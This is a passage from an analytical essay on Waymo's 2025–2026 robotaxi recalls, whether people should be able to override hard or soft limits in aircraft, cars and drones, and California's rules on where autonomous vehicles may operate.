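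Waymo designed its cars not to hold up certain "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. For some time this caused no known trouble around stopped school buses. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The new software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

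The new software no longer treats getting out of the way as more important than staying put for the bus. That ranking was presumably wrong before August too, but it did no harm while the software seldom concluded that a waiting car was in the way. It became harmful after a change to the prediction software, which is a good reason to retest old priorities after every update, including updates that don't touch them.

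The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

Cars continued to pass school buses after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes in the school year, five of them after Waymo had assured it that new software would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes a pass on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote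 assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had stopped the car correctly, but the human assistant failed to recognise a school bus with active signals.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had been adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

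That majority may look worse for Waymo than it is, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the update, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. If there had been 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the update and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, 60% would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by about three quarters. NHTSA has not published its total, so outsiders cannot calculate the real change in the rate, but the later incidents show that the update did not end the problem.

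### Floods: fewer permitted conditions, the same driving

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car drove into floodwater it had detected. This happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo said in its filing with NHTSA that, because of the defect, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

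This is mainly a failure to rank. The software had a warning that should have stopped the car, but it ranked continuing at reduced speed above stopping. Waymo says the defect is limited to higher-speed roads, which suggests that the software gave weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic, though the company hasn't said so. The robotaxi that stopped on a freeway showed that this danger is real. There was also a failure to restrict, because a car kept away from roads likely to flood doesn't have to either enter deep water or stop in the lane.

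The interim remedy of 20 April, which consisted of weather controls and map changes, addressed only the restriction. Waymo could make these changes the same day because it did not need to know why the software had kept driving. The filing describes no change to how a car behaves once it reaches the water, so a car that still meets a flood on a fast road may slow down and drive in.

In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied the full remedy and required an amended report. The cars that got stuck in San Francisco that November don't show that the interim measures failed, because the recall concerned faster roads and those cars may have been on ordinary city streets.

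### Freeway work zones: a cause with "and/or" in it

One Waymo car entered a closed freeway work zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo reports that the cars drove past closure signs on the ramps without recognising them. These were failures of restriction as well as perception. The road authority had planned the closures in advance, and the cars would not have needed to read the signs if their maps had shown the closures.

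Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added operational measures, including better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the work zone.

The robotaxi behind the lorry shows why "and/or" may be an honest description. If the software multiplies a penalty by an estimated probability, setting the penalty too low has the same effect as underestimating the probability, and one car can have both faults. Engineers with the records can tell them apart by testing whether the car would still have entered the lane if the software had treated the closure as certain. If so, its priorities were wrong. Waymo has not published such an analysis, or said how many of the seven cars had each fault.

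The company restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It submitted its report to NHTSA on 17 June and amended it on 2 July. According to the amended version, the new software recognises work zones better and gives them higher priority over other hazards. The car also slows down when it detects that it may be in one. This last change is good because it works even when the estimate is uncertain. In the example, an estimate of 40% was too low to keep the car out of the closed lane, but it could be enough to slow it down once inside. Waymo also made operational changes to keep cars out of planned work zones, and made remote staff better able to help a car that enters one.

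Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. None of the 13 entries caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

### November 2026: more closed lanes, and an officer out of sight

Cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered coned-off freeway lanes.

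Wilkins also quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which he credits to California's DMV, though the document he links to is the recall report. The wording mainly suggests a perception problem but could also cover a problem with priorities. Waymo also failed to restrict freeway driving promptly in the autumn. In May, it had done so within a day of the seven entries, but in the autumn it was still running freeway trips after eight entries in five weeks. It stopped them across the country only after California had barred its cars from the state's freeways. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

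The June remedy did not solve the problem, but it may still have helped. It covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also includes the sixth generation, and some of the 11 entries may have involved the newer cars. Waymo has also not published how many closed lanes its cars avoided over the same months, so the rate of failure is unknown.

The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but that something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The most likely explanation is that the software stopped applying those directions when the officer was out of view.

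School buses pose a similar problem, because in both situations the car has to stay stopped until something releases it. A designer can require positive evidence to end the stop, such as a retracted stop arm or a wave from the officer, so that the car stays stopped even if its view is blocked. But if the officer finishes directing traffic and leaves without waving the car on, it will wait at the junction indefinitely. The rule therefore needs another way to end the stop, perhaps after a check by a remote assistant. The Austin case shows how such a check can go wrong.

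### What the crash comparison can show

Waymo responds to such criticism by pointing to its crash record. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Rivers cites a Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

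Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's benchmark, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. The comparison is much better evidence than a list of recalls for judging whether the fleet as a whole injures fewer people than human drivers would over the same miles.

An overall injury-crash rate is poor evidence about any particular limit, because rare situations barely affect an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs beside a freeway work zone, and on those miles Waymo's cars were 50 times as likely as a human driver to injure someone. If they had 82% fewer injury crashes everywhere else, the overall reduction would still be 81.5%.

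Crossings that end without a collision don't affect the average. The two freeway recalls list 24 entries with no collision, which is too few to establish much. If one entry in ten led to a collision, a run of 24 without one would still happen about 8% of the time. The evidence is even weaker than that because the entries were not independent, as cars that share software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Five happened in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another and three on 9 November.

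The comparison also covers software that Waymo has since replaced. The school bus fault became widespread within weeks of a new release, and millions of good miles on earlier versions had shown no sign of it.

The recalls have the opposite weakness, because they explain how a car came to cross a line but not whether people cross it more or less often. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, which makes the 12 school bus citations roughly one for every 1.3 million miles. The rate of illegal passes is at least that high, since a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the company did not include those rates in its report. In the Austin incident of 12 January, one Waymo and five vehicles driven by people passed the stopped bus.

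## Whether a person may override the limit

In Austin, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Software that nobody could override would have kept the car where it was, but it would also strand a car behind a bus with a jammed stop arm.

Makers of aircraft, cars and drones have all had to decide whether a person can override a limit. A hard limit holds whatever the person commands, while a soft limit warns or resists but still lets the person exceed it. The three industries have chosen differently, and their records help show when each kind of limit works.

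### Airbus caps the pilot, Boeing pushes back

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces, so the designer can decide how much of each command the computers pass on. Airbus uses hard limits in "normal law", the mode that applies when everything is working. Airbus (2023) lists protections against stalling, flying too fast and pitching too steeply.

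According to the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2014), the computers on the Airbus A350 stop the pilot from raising the nose more than 30 degrees, lowering it more than 15 degrees, or banking more than 67 degrees. They also cap the load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, at about 2.5 g with the flaps retracted. In steady level flight, the load factor is 1 g.

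An aircraft that holds its height while banked at an angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ. At the 67-degree bank limit this is 2.56, so the aircraft reaches its bank and load limits at nearly the same point. Airbus also sets a soft bank limit at 33 degrees. If the pilot banks further and then lets go of the stick, the aircraft rolls back towards 33 degrees.

Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, beginning with the 777, discourage pilots from exceeding certain limits but let them do it. When the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by continuing to turn it. The control column becomes harder to pull back as the aircraft nears a stall. Boeing sets no hard cap on load factor.

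Regulators require a large airliner to withstand 2.5 g without lasting damage (the limit load) and 3.75 g, one and a half times as much, for three seconds without breaking (the ultimate load). Aviation Today (1999) pointed out that an Airbus pilot cannot use the strength between these two loads.

That strength could matter in a dive. For an aircraft descending at 30 degrees and 170 m/s, pulling out at 2.5 g takes about 250 m of height, and pulling out at 3.75 g takes about 140 m. A pilot facing a ridge would want the extra 110 m, even if the maneuver bent the wing. Boeing argues that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should have the final say. The FAA notes that some pilots are used to having this reserve for extreme emergencies, such as avoiding a collision.

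The reserve is available only at high speed, though. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 80 m/s in level flight can reach at most (*v*/80)² g at speed *v* in m/s. Below about 126 m/s, or 246 knots, its wings stall before they reach 2.5 g. American rules generally hold aircraft to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so the load cap would barely restrict this aircraft near the ground.

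Airbus argues that hard limits let pilots use more of the aircraft's capability. Pilots can pull the stick fully back at once without judging how hard they can safely pull, and Airbus's guidance for crews (2023) tells them to do this if they suddenly have to avoid something. The argument is strongest for the stall limit, because pulling beyond the stall angle reduces lift and a pilot would gain almost nothing by overriding it. The case for a hard load cap is weaker because the aircraft has unused strength beyond it. The FAA found no safety reason to oppose the cap, although it acknowledged in later certification conditions that such protections can restrict manoeuvrability.

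### China Airlines 006: a recovery at twice the certified load

Supporters of soft limits often cite an accident on 19 February 1985, when a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power in one of its four engines while cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the captain concentrated on the engine and the falling speed while the autopilot steered against the uneven thrust, until it could steer no further. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived, with its nose as much as 69 degrees below the horizon. At one point it lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds.

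The captain regained control and levelled off at about 9,500 feet. The flight recorder registered peaks of 4.8 g and 5.1 g during the descent. The second peak was twice the limit load for a large airliner and about a third more than the ultimate load. The forces tore large pieces off the tail and left the wingtips bent upwards by two to three inches. The crew landed safely in San Francisco, but two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

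The 747SP had conventional controls, without Airbus's hard limits or Boeing's later soft ones. Its survival shows that an airframe can hold together well beyond its certified load. The aircraft may have survived partly because it was light. At 440,000 pounds, it needed about 2.2 million pounds of lift to reach 5.1 g, whereas a 747SP at its maximum weight of about 700,000 pounds would need 2.6 million pounds to reach 3.75 g.

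The accident does not show that the crew needed 5.1 g to survive. When the load peaked, the aircraft was still 19,000 feet (5.8 km) above the sea. Even from a vertical dive at a steady 280 m/s, pulling out at 2.5 g takes only about 4.1 km of height. The captain had lost track of which way was up while in cloud, and began to recover when the aircraft emerged at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Airbus's limits on bank and pitch, if working, would probably have prevented the dive.

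### Qantas 72: a protection acting on false data

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB, explains how the flight computers came to use some of them. The computers compared three measurements of the angle at which the wings met the air. If one of the two they normally averaged was far off, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But when false spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, the computers could treat a spike as a valid measurement.

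The true angle was about 2 degrees, but the spikes read more than 50, which would mean a deep stall. The stall protection pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on the stick within about a second, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It dropped 690 feet before climbing back, and fell again less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many hit the ceiling, and at least 60 passengers had not fastened their seat belts.

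This is good evidence that a hard limit can cause harm when its data are wrong, but weaker evidence that an override would have prevented the injuries. According to the full ATSB report, the elevators had already reached their furthest nose-down position when the captain pulled back, and the strongest downward force came a second later. If the aircraft had responded to the stick immediately, the drop would have been less severe, but the captain could not have reacted in time to stop it.

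Investigators also found no other case of the fault in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and they thought a worse outcome was very unlikely. There is no comparable count of the stalls that the same protection prevented. Airbus kept the hard limit and redesigned the software so that, according to the ATSB (2011), incorrect data from any single unit can no longer affect it.

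An override is useful only if the person understands what is happening, knows what to do and has time to do it, so it does not solve the problem of false data either. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because one angle sensor on each was faulty. The pilots could counter it with the trim switches on their control wheels, and could disconnect the electric trim altogether, but both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

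### Speed limiters that drivers can ignore

The European Union chose a soft limit for speeding. Since July 2024, every new car sold there has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from road signs, a map or both, and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Manufacturers can choose the response: a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or an automatic cut in power. Drivers can override any of these or switch the system off, though it comes back on the next time they start the car.

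Legislators gave the system's errors as the main reason for the off switch. The regulation mentions bad weather, conflicting markings at roadworks, and misleading, damaged or missing road signs. Its technical rules require the system to be right over only about 90% of the distance in a test drive.

Suppose a car on a 110 km/h motorway takes its limit from a 50 km/h sign on a slip road. A soft system gives the driver an annoying warning, while a hard one slows the car to 50 km/h with much faster traffic behind it. If the car instead reads the limit as 110 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, neither system does anything.

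Drivers also argue that they may need extra speed to finish overtaking. A car that needs to gain 60 m on a lorry doing 80 km/h takes 5.4 seconds at 120 km/h and 10.8 seconds at 100 km/h. A driver who pulled out expecting to do 120 would be in trouble if the car stopped accelerating at 100, but a driver who knew about the cap would wait for a longer gap. An override is therefore valuable partly because people have planned to use it, and the same is true for pilots who are used to spare strength in their aircraft.

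The best evidence on the system's effect comes from research done before it became compulsory. Carsten and Tate estimated in 2005 that a speed limiter drivers could not override would prevent about 20% of injury accidents in Great Britain and 37% of fatal ones. For systems that only advised drivers, or that drivers could switch on and off, they estimated that about 10% of injury accidents would be prevented. They predicted these figures from the relationship between speed and accidents rather than by counting crashes, but the figures suggest that a soft limit gives up roughly half the benefit.

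A trial led by the University of Leeds suggests why. For four months, 79 drivers used cars with a limiter that they could override. Speeding fell, particularly at the highest speeds. But Lai and Carsten, who analysed the results, found that the drivers whose safety stood to benefit most from the limiter were the most likely to override it. Both supporters and opponents of the system can cite these findings.

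The form of the soft limit matters too. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected to the cheapest option, a beep, because drivers find it annoying and switch it off. A pedal that pushes back is harder to ignore and still lets the driver accelerate when the system has the wrong limit. Given the error rate, the pedal seems the best of the permitted designs.

### DJI turns its no-fly zones into warnings

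The Chinese company DJI, which makes most of the world's consumer drones, introduced a geofence in 2013. In January 2015, days after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds, DJI announced that it would disable flights within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington (Kedmey, 2015). Later that year, according to Fortune (2015), it added live data on temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires, and a function that let users authorise their own flights.

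On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its remaining no-fly zones in the United States with "enhanced warning zones". Its app still warns a pilot who is about to fly over an airport or a power station, but no longer prevents the flight. DJI (2025) said this returned control to operators, who bear final responsibility under aviation rules.

In a second statement, DJI gave more practical reasons. A pilot could get immediate FAA approval to fly near an airport through an automated system, but then had to apply to DJI as well and wait for someone to review the request. This delayed police and rescue teams. DJI's zones also followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's map, and in more than ten years no regulator had made geofencing compulsory. The company's head of policy, Adam Welsh, added that the geofence "was never going to stop a bad actor" (DroneXL, 2025).

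These problems are real, but most did not require DJI to remove the block. The company fixed the mismatch by loading the FAA's map, and it could have enforced that map. The delay came from manual review, and DJI could have let the FAA's approval unlock the drone automatically. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University had recommended linking the two systems, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. They had also found that geofencing did little to deter unauthorised flights unless it strictly restricted them, which is a reason to doubt that warnings will work. As for bad actors, DJI says it built the geofence to stop people from entering restricted airspace by mistake.

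Cost was another factor. The Verge's *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, based on an interview with Welsh and a colleague, includes savings on the staff who handled the no-fly zones.

Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy team, called the change a "remarkable shift in drone safety strategy" and said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had made flying safer. The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* quotes him and challenges two of DJI's claims. The company said a similar change in Europe had shown no sign of added risk, but mandatory no-fly zones reportedly remained around British airports. DJI also said authorities could now catch offenders through Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate. But days before the change, a DJI drone had damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, and the drone was so light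 that it may not have needed Remote ID.

Later data weaken the Remote ID argument further. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA’s Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) describes research for the FAA that used Remote ID signals from more than 6,000 flights. JDA Solutions' *ERAU’s team flags UAS risks; will White House DRONE DOMINANCE delay fixes???* reports from the same study that only about half of commercially registered drones complied with Remote ID by April 2025, and that sensors received most signals from within a mile. Nearly 90% of the drones tracked were DJI's, so one company's choice set the limit for most of the traffic. The researchers treated the loss of the geofence as a major safety concern. Measuring the effect of that loss would require comparing how often drones entered restricted airspace before and after it.

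The American government has since turned to legal limits. In 2026 the FAA proposed drone restrictions over critical sites, generally from the ground up to 400 feet. *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (sUAS News, 2026) compares them to a "virtual no trespassing sign". The restrictions would make a flight illegal but would not stop the drone. The telecommunications regulator, the FCC, proposed withdrawing from sale DJI models that it had already approved, according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*.

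People can also bypass hard limits. In October 2026, DJI warned of a pirated copy of its app that lets drones take off in prohibited zones and turns off Remote ID (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*). If a block is too strict or too slow to lift, more people will look for a way around it, and anyone using a pirated app no longer gets even the warnings.

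### When each design works better

The choice depends on how often the person is right when the limit gets in the way, and on what each kind of mistake costs. Consider only the occasions when someone wants to cross a limit. Let *q* be the share of them on which crossing would be the right thing to do. With a soft limit, the person crosses on a share *b* of those occasions, and wrongly crosses on a share *a* of the others. If being held back wrongly does harm *H*, and crossing wrongly does harm *C*, the soft limit is better when

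*q·b·H* > (1 − *q*)·*a·C*

Suppose crossing the limit is right one time in ten, and people cross on 90% of the occasions when they should and 30% of the occasions when they shouldn't. A soft limit, which people can override, is then better than a hard one only if wrongly stopping them is more than three times as harmful as a wrong crossing. If crossing is right only one time in a hundred, that threshold rises to 33 times.

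**Sensing** affects *q*, because unreliable sensors make the limit wrong more often. **Time** affects *b*. The captain of Qantas 72 had about a second, too little for an override to do much good. If the **person has information the sensors lack**, such as a permit or the sight of a damaged road sign, *q* rises. **Harm to others** raises *C* and probably *a* as well, since people take more risks when someone else bears them.

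| Limit | Sensing | Time to decide | What the person may know | Whom a wrong crossing harms | Design that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall angle | Very reliable, with rare faults | Seconds or less | Rarely anything that helps | People on board | Hard, with well-checked sensors |
| Load factor | Very reliable | Seconds | An obstacle ahead | People on board | Either |
| Road speed limit | Often wrong | Seconds | The actual limit | Often people outside the car | Soft, with firm resistance |
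| Airspace around an airport | Reliable | Minutes, before take-off | That the flight has permission | People in other aircraft | Hard, with a quick electronic release |

The last row is the opposite of what DJI chose. The drone's position is usually accurate to a few metres, the pilot has time to ask for permission, and the people at risk are in other aircraft. The pilot may know about a permit that the drone has no record of, but the issuing authority could send the permit to the drone.

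The inequality omits the risk that people who find a limit annoying will disable it altogether. Because of this risk, the designers of the F-16's ground collision system ranked not impeding the pilot above preventing crashes.

### When nobody is on board

There is less reason for an empty driverless car to cross a limit in an emergency, because it has no passengers to protect. In Austin, waiting longer behind the bus would have caused some delay. A stopped car can still harm others, for example by blocking an ambulance.

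A remote operator has less information than a pilot. The operator sees the scene through the car's cameras, with a delay, and does not feel the road. The delay rules out last-second overrides. Remote help suits a car that has already stopped, because the operator then has time to look. The operator also faces no personal risk, unlike a pilot, and may be switching between several cars.

The operator's answer can be wrong, so it should not always be enough to release the car. A car that has stopped for a possible school bus should stay stopped while its software still detects flashing red lights, and the company should send someone to the scene if the bus seems to have broken down. This is a better safeguard than requiring two people to agree before the car passes, because both would watch the same video and a stop arm hidden by glare would mislead them both.

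A police officer at a junction can see the whole scene and may know that a closed lane is safe to use. But the car has to recognise the officer, and if it obeys anyone in a reflective jacket who waves, a thief or a prankster can direct it too. To reduce this danger, designers should require proof of identity, such as a call to the operations centre, before the car obeys a command to cross a limit. Anyone should still be able to make the car stop or slow down when it can do so safely, because a false command of that kind usually causes only a delay.

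Even a genuine officer can lift only some limits. An officer who waves a car through a coned-off lane widens *A*, the set of situations that the authorities allow, but cannot widen *P*, the set that the car can physically handle. If the officer waves the car towards a flooded dip because a fire engine has just driven through, the car should stay where it is. The officer may know that the road is open, but probably doesn't know how deep the water is or at what depth the car floats.

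## Who sets the limit

The company that built a robotaxi usually proposes the lasting limits on where and when it may drive. A public authority may then approve those limits, tighten them or leave them alone. A police officer can open a closed lane to the car for a few minutes.

In April 2026, California adopted new rules that its DMV calls the most comprehensive in the United States. Freeway driving is an example of how they work. Waymo asked for permission to drive on freeways, and the state granted it, then withdrew it in November 2026.

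### How California approves a limit

Under section 228.08 of the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to run a driverless service identifies its own operational design domain (ODD) and certifies that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside it. The company also describes its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicles are acceptably safe. Before applying, it must have tested ordinary cars for at least 50,000 miles across the intended ODD.

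The department must approve a complete application if it is satisfied, based on the testing, that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules set no numerical threshold for an unreasonable risk.

The mileage requirement proves little about rare conditions. If a car meets a flooded dip once every 100,000 miles on average, there is a 61% chance it will complete its required 50,000 miles without meeting one. For such conditions, the California DMV has to rely on the safety case, which outside experts may help it review. The DMV receives a description of the evidence rather than all of it because, it explains, the full material may be highly technical and voluminous.

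Once the company has its permit, it needs new approval under section 228.12 for certain changes, including a new type of road, a new area, a rise of more than 15 mph in top speed, and the removal of a condition it had listed as restricted. For an ordinary car, the company must drive another 25,000 test miles, update its safety case and pay $3,275. It can usually tighten its own limits without approval, which is sensible because a limit that is too tight mostly causes delay.

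How many changes these triggers catch depends on how broad the first ODD was, and Waymo's is very broad. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reproduces the version the DMV approved on 21 November 2025. It covers freeways and every other type of road, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo therefore cannot trigger a review by adding a road type or raising its top speed. The 2025 amendment instead added new areas, such as San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai.

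Within that ODD, Waymo sets narrower limits, which it calls "dynamic operating parameters". It may keep some or all of its cars away from certain road features, or off the road at certain times or in certain weather. It can relax these limits without the department's approval, as long as the cars stay inside the approved ODD.

The approval rule may even encourage this. A company that declares "no rain above 7.6 mm/h" has to apply before it can drop the limit. It could avoid applying by declaring "all rain" and quietly keeping its cars in during storms.

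### What "incapable" can mean

The certification can be literally true of a geofence, but not of conditions that the car must perceive. A forecast may keep the fleet off the road before a snowstorm, but a car already on the road has to recognise ice for itself, and it can still drive on ice that it fails to recognise. Waymo also gives no measurement for "widespread" in its exclusion, so it is unclear whether one frozen bridge counts.

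The rules seem to allow for a car ending up outside its operational design domain (ODD), since they require the company to describe how the car reacts there. For bad weather and other restricted conditions, the company may explain how the system safely stops driving instead of showing that it cannot drive in them at all.

The word "designed" weakens the certification further. If a car drives onto ice, the company can reply that it designed the car not to, so the certification was true when it was signed. For conditions the car has to perceive, the company is then certifying only what it intended. A detection rate would be more useful. Suppose a company certified that its cars recognised ice at 80 m in 995 of 1,000 test encounters. The department could decide whether five misses were acceptable, and later check the figure against the fleet's records.

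Even a perfect certification of this kind would not have covered the situations behind Waymo's recalls. Waymo's approved ODD includes school buses and freeway work zones, so a car that enters a closed lane in a work zone is still within its ODD. Flooded streets appear to be included too, since the only weather the ODD excludes is snow and ice. These situations fall under a separate certification, in which the company certifies that its system is designed to detect and respond to roadway situations lawfully.

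### When the car may break a traffic rule

The car must be designed to follow the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of its occupants or other road users.

Some exception is needed, because a car should be able to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist who has fallen in front of it. But the car's software applies the exception within a fraction of a second, using risk estimates that its maker designed, and nobody outside the company reviews the decision beforehand.

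When the robotaxi came up behind a slowing lorry, its software's incomplete estimate was that steering into the coned-off lane was safer than braking, so entering the lane would count as enhancing safety. The word "necessary" should rule this out, since the car could have braked instead, but a company could argue that the manoeuvre was necessary because braking had the higher estimated risk.

Read literally, the phrase "and/or" also lets a car break a rule to protect its passengers even if this endangers someone else. It is also unclear whether a worker standing in a closed lane counts as a road user. The department probably intended neither problem, and could fix both by letting a car break a rule only when this reduces the total risk to everyone nearby.

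### Two minutes to clear an area

Emergency officials can close an area to robotaxis without going through the DMV. A state law of 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, created this power, and since 1 July 2026 companies have had to certify that they can comply. The process has four steps:

1. A police officer, firefighter or dispatcher sends the company a message identifying the place. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* accepts a street address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary description.
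2. The company turns the description into a boundary on its map.
3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company instructs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The instruction stays in force for as long as the official specifies.

This kind of limit suits an emergency because the cars don't have to recognise the hazard themselves. An officer who knows that a dip in the road has flooded can close it to the whole fleet, including cars whose cameras would have missed the water.

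The two-minute limit applies only to the instruction, though, so the street may take longer to clear. A car doing 25 mph covers about 1.3 km in two minutes, so one that is a kilometre away when the message arrives could reach the fire before it receives the instruction. A car boxed in by traffic may be unable to leave. The department's announcement of the rules goes further than the regulation, stating that cars may not enter the area and that any car inside must exit. An earlier draft of the regulation also went further, but the department changed it after commenters objected that it exceeded the law. The final wording is fair to companies, which control their instructions but not the traffic, but it does not guarantee firefighters a clear street.

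### The freeway order of 11 November 2026

The state can also narrow an ODD after approving it. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on California freeways but left surface streets open, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

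Two incidents led to the order. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesman stressed that both incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar entries on 18 May.

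The department normally has to give 30 days' notice before restricting a permit, but two sections let it act immediately when it finds an imminent hazard. Section 228.22 lists possible restrictions, including a smaller ODD, shorter hours and a requirement for a test driver on board. Its clause on immediate action refers to the hazard of "testing", although the section is about deployment, which looks like a drafting mistake. Section 228.24 explicitly refers to deployment, so it is the stronger legal basis for acting immediately.

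The same section lets the department immediately suspend any vehicle under an open federal recall of its driving system. Once Waymo filed its November recall over closed freeway lanes, California could have suspended the recalled cars on its roads, a much harsher step than its freeway order.

The California DMV defines an imminent hazard as a condition with "a substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur before an investigation can be completed. The definition does not require an injury, and none had occurred when the department made its finding about Waymo. The company's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in about six weeks that autumn. Whether the finding was justified depends on how often such an entry would lead to a serious collision, which nobody knows. If each entry carried a 1% chance of a serious collision, another 11 would carry a chance of about 10%. At 10% per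 entry, the chance would be 69%. Since the entries had continued after a remedy, and people were working in the closed lanes, the department seems to have been right to stop the driving before investigating.

The order prohibits all freeway driving to prevent mistakes on very few miles. A narrower ban on entering work zones would not have helped, because obeying it depends on the same perception that had failed. A freeway is easy to identify on a map, so Waymo can comply reliably and outsiders can check that it does. A ban on night driving would also have been easy to check. If most closures happen at night, as is common on busy freeways, it would have removed much of the danger and kept the daytime service.

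To have the freeway restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The rules require the department to lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem, but they set no threshold. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. It can collect some of these on the road because the order still allows testing with trained specialists at the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). When a specialist takes over near a closure, Waymo would have to work out whether the car would have entered it.

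Waymo had five days to request a hearing, and the department would have had to hold it within 21 days of the request. The order would have stayed in force in the meantime, and the department's director or a staff member the director appointed would have conducted the hearing. The order did not become public until 17 November, six days after it took effect. The rules require a company to notify the owners of the affected vehicles, but Waymo owns its cars, so that requirement did nothing to inform passengers or road crews.

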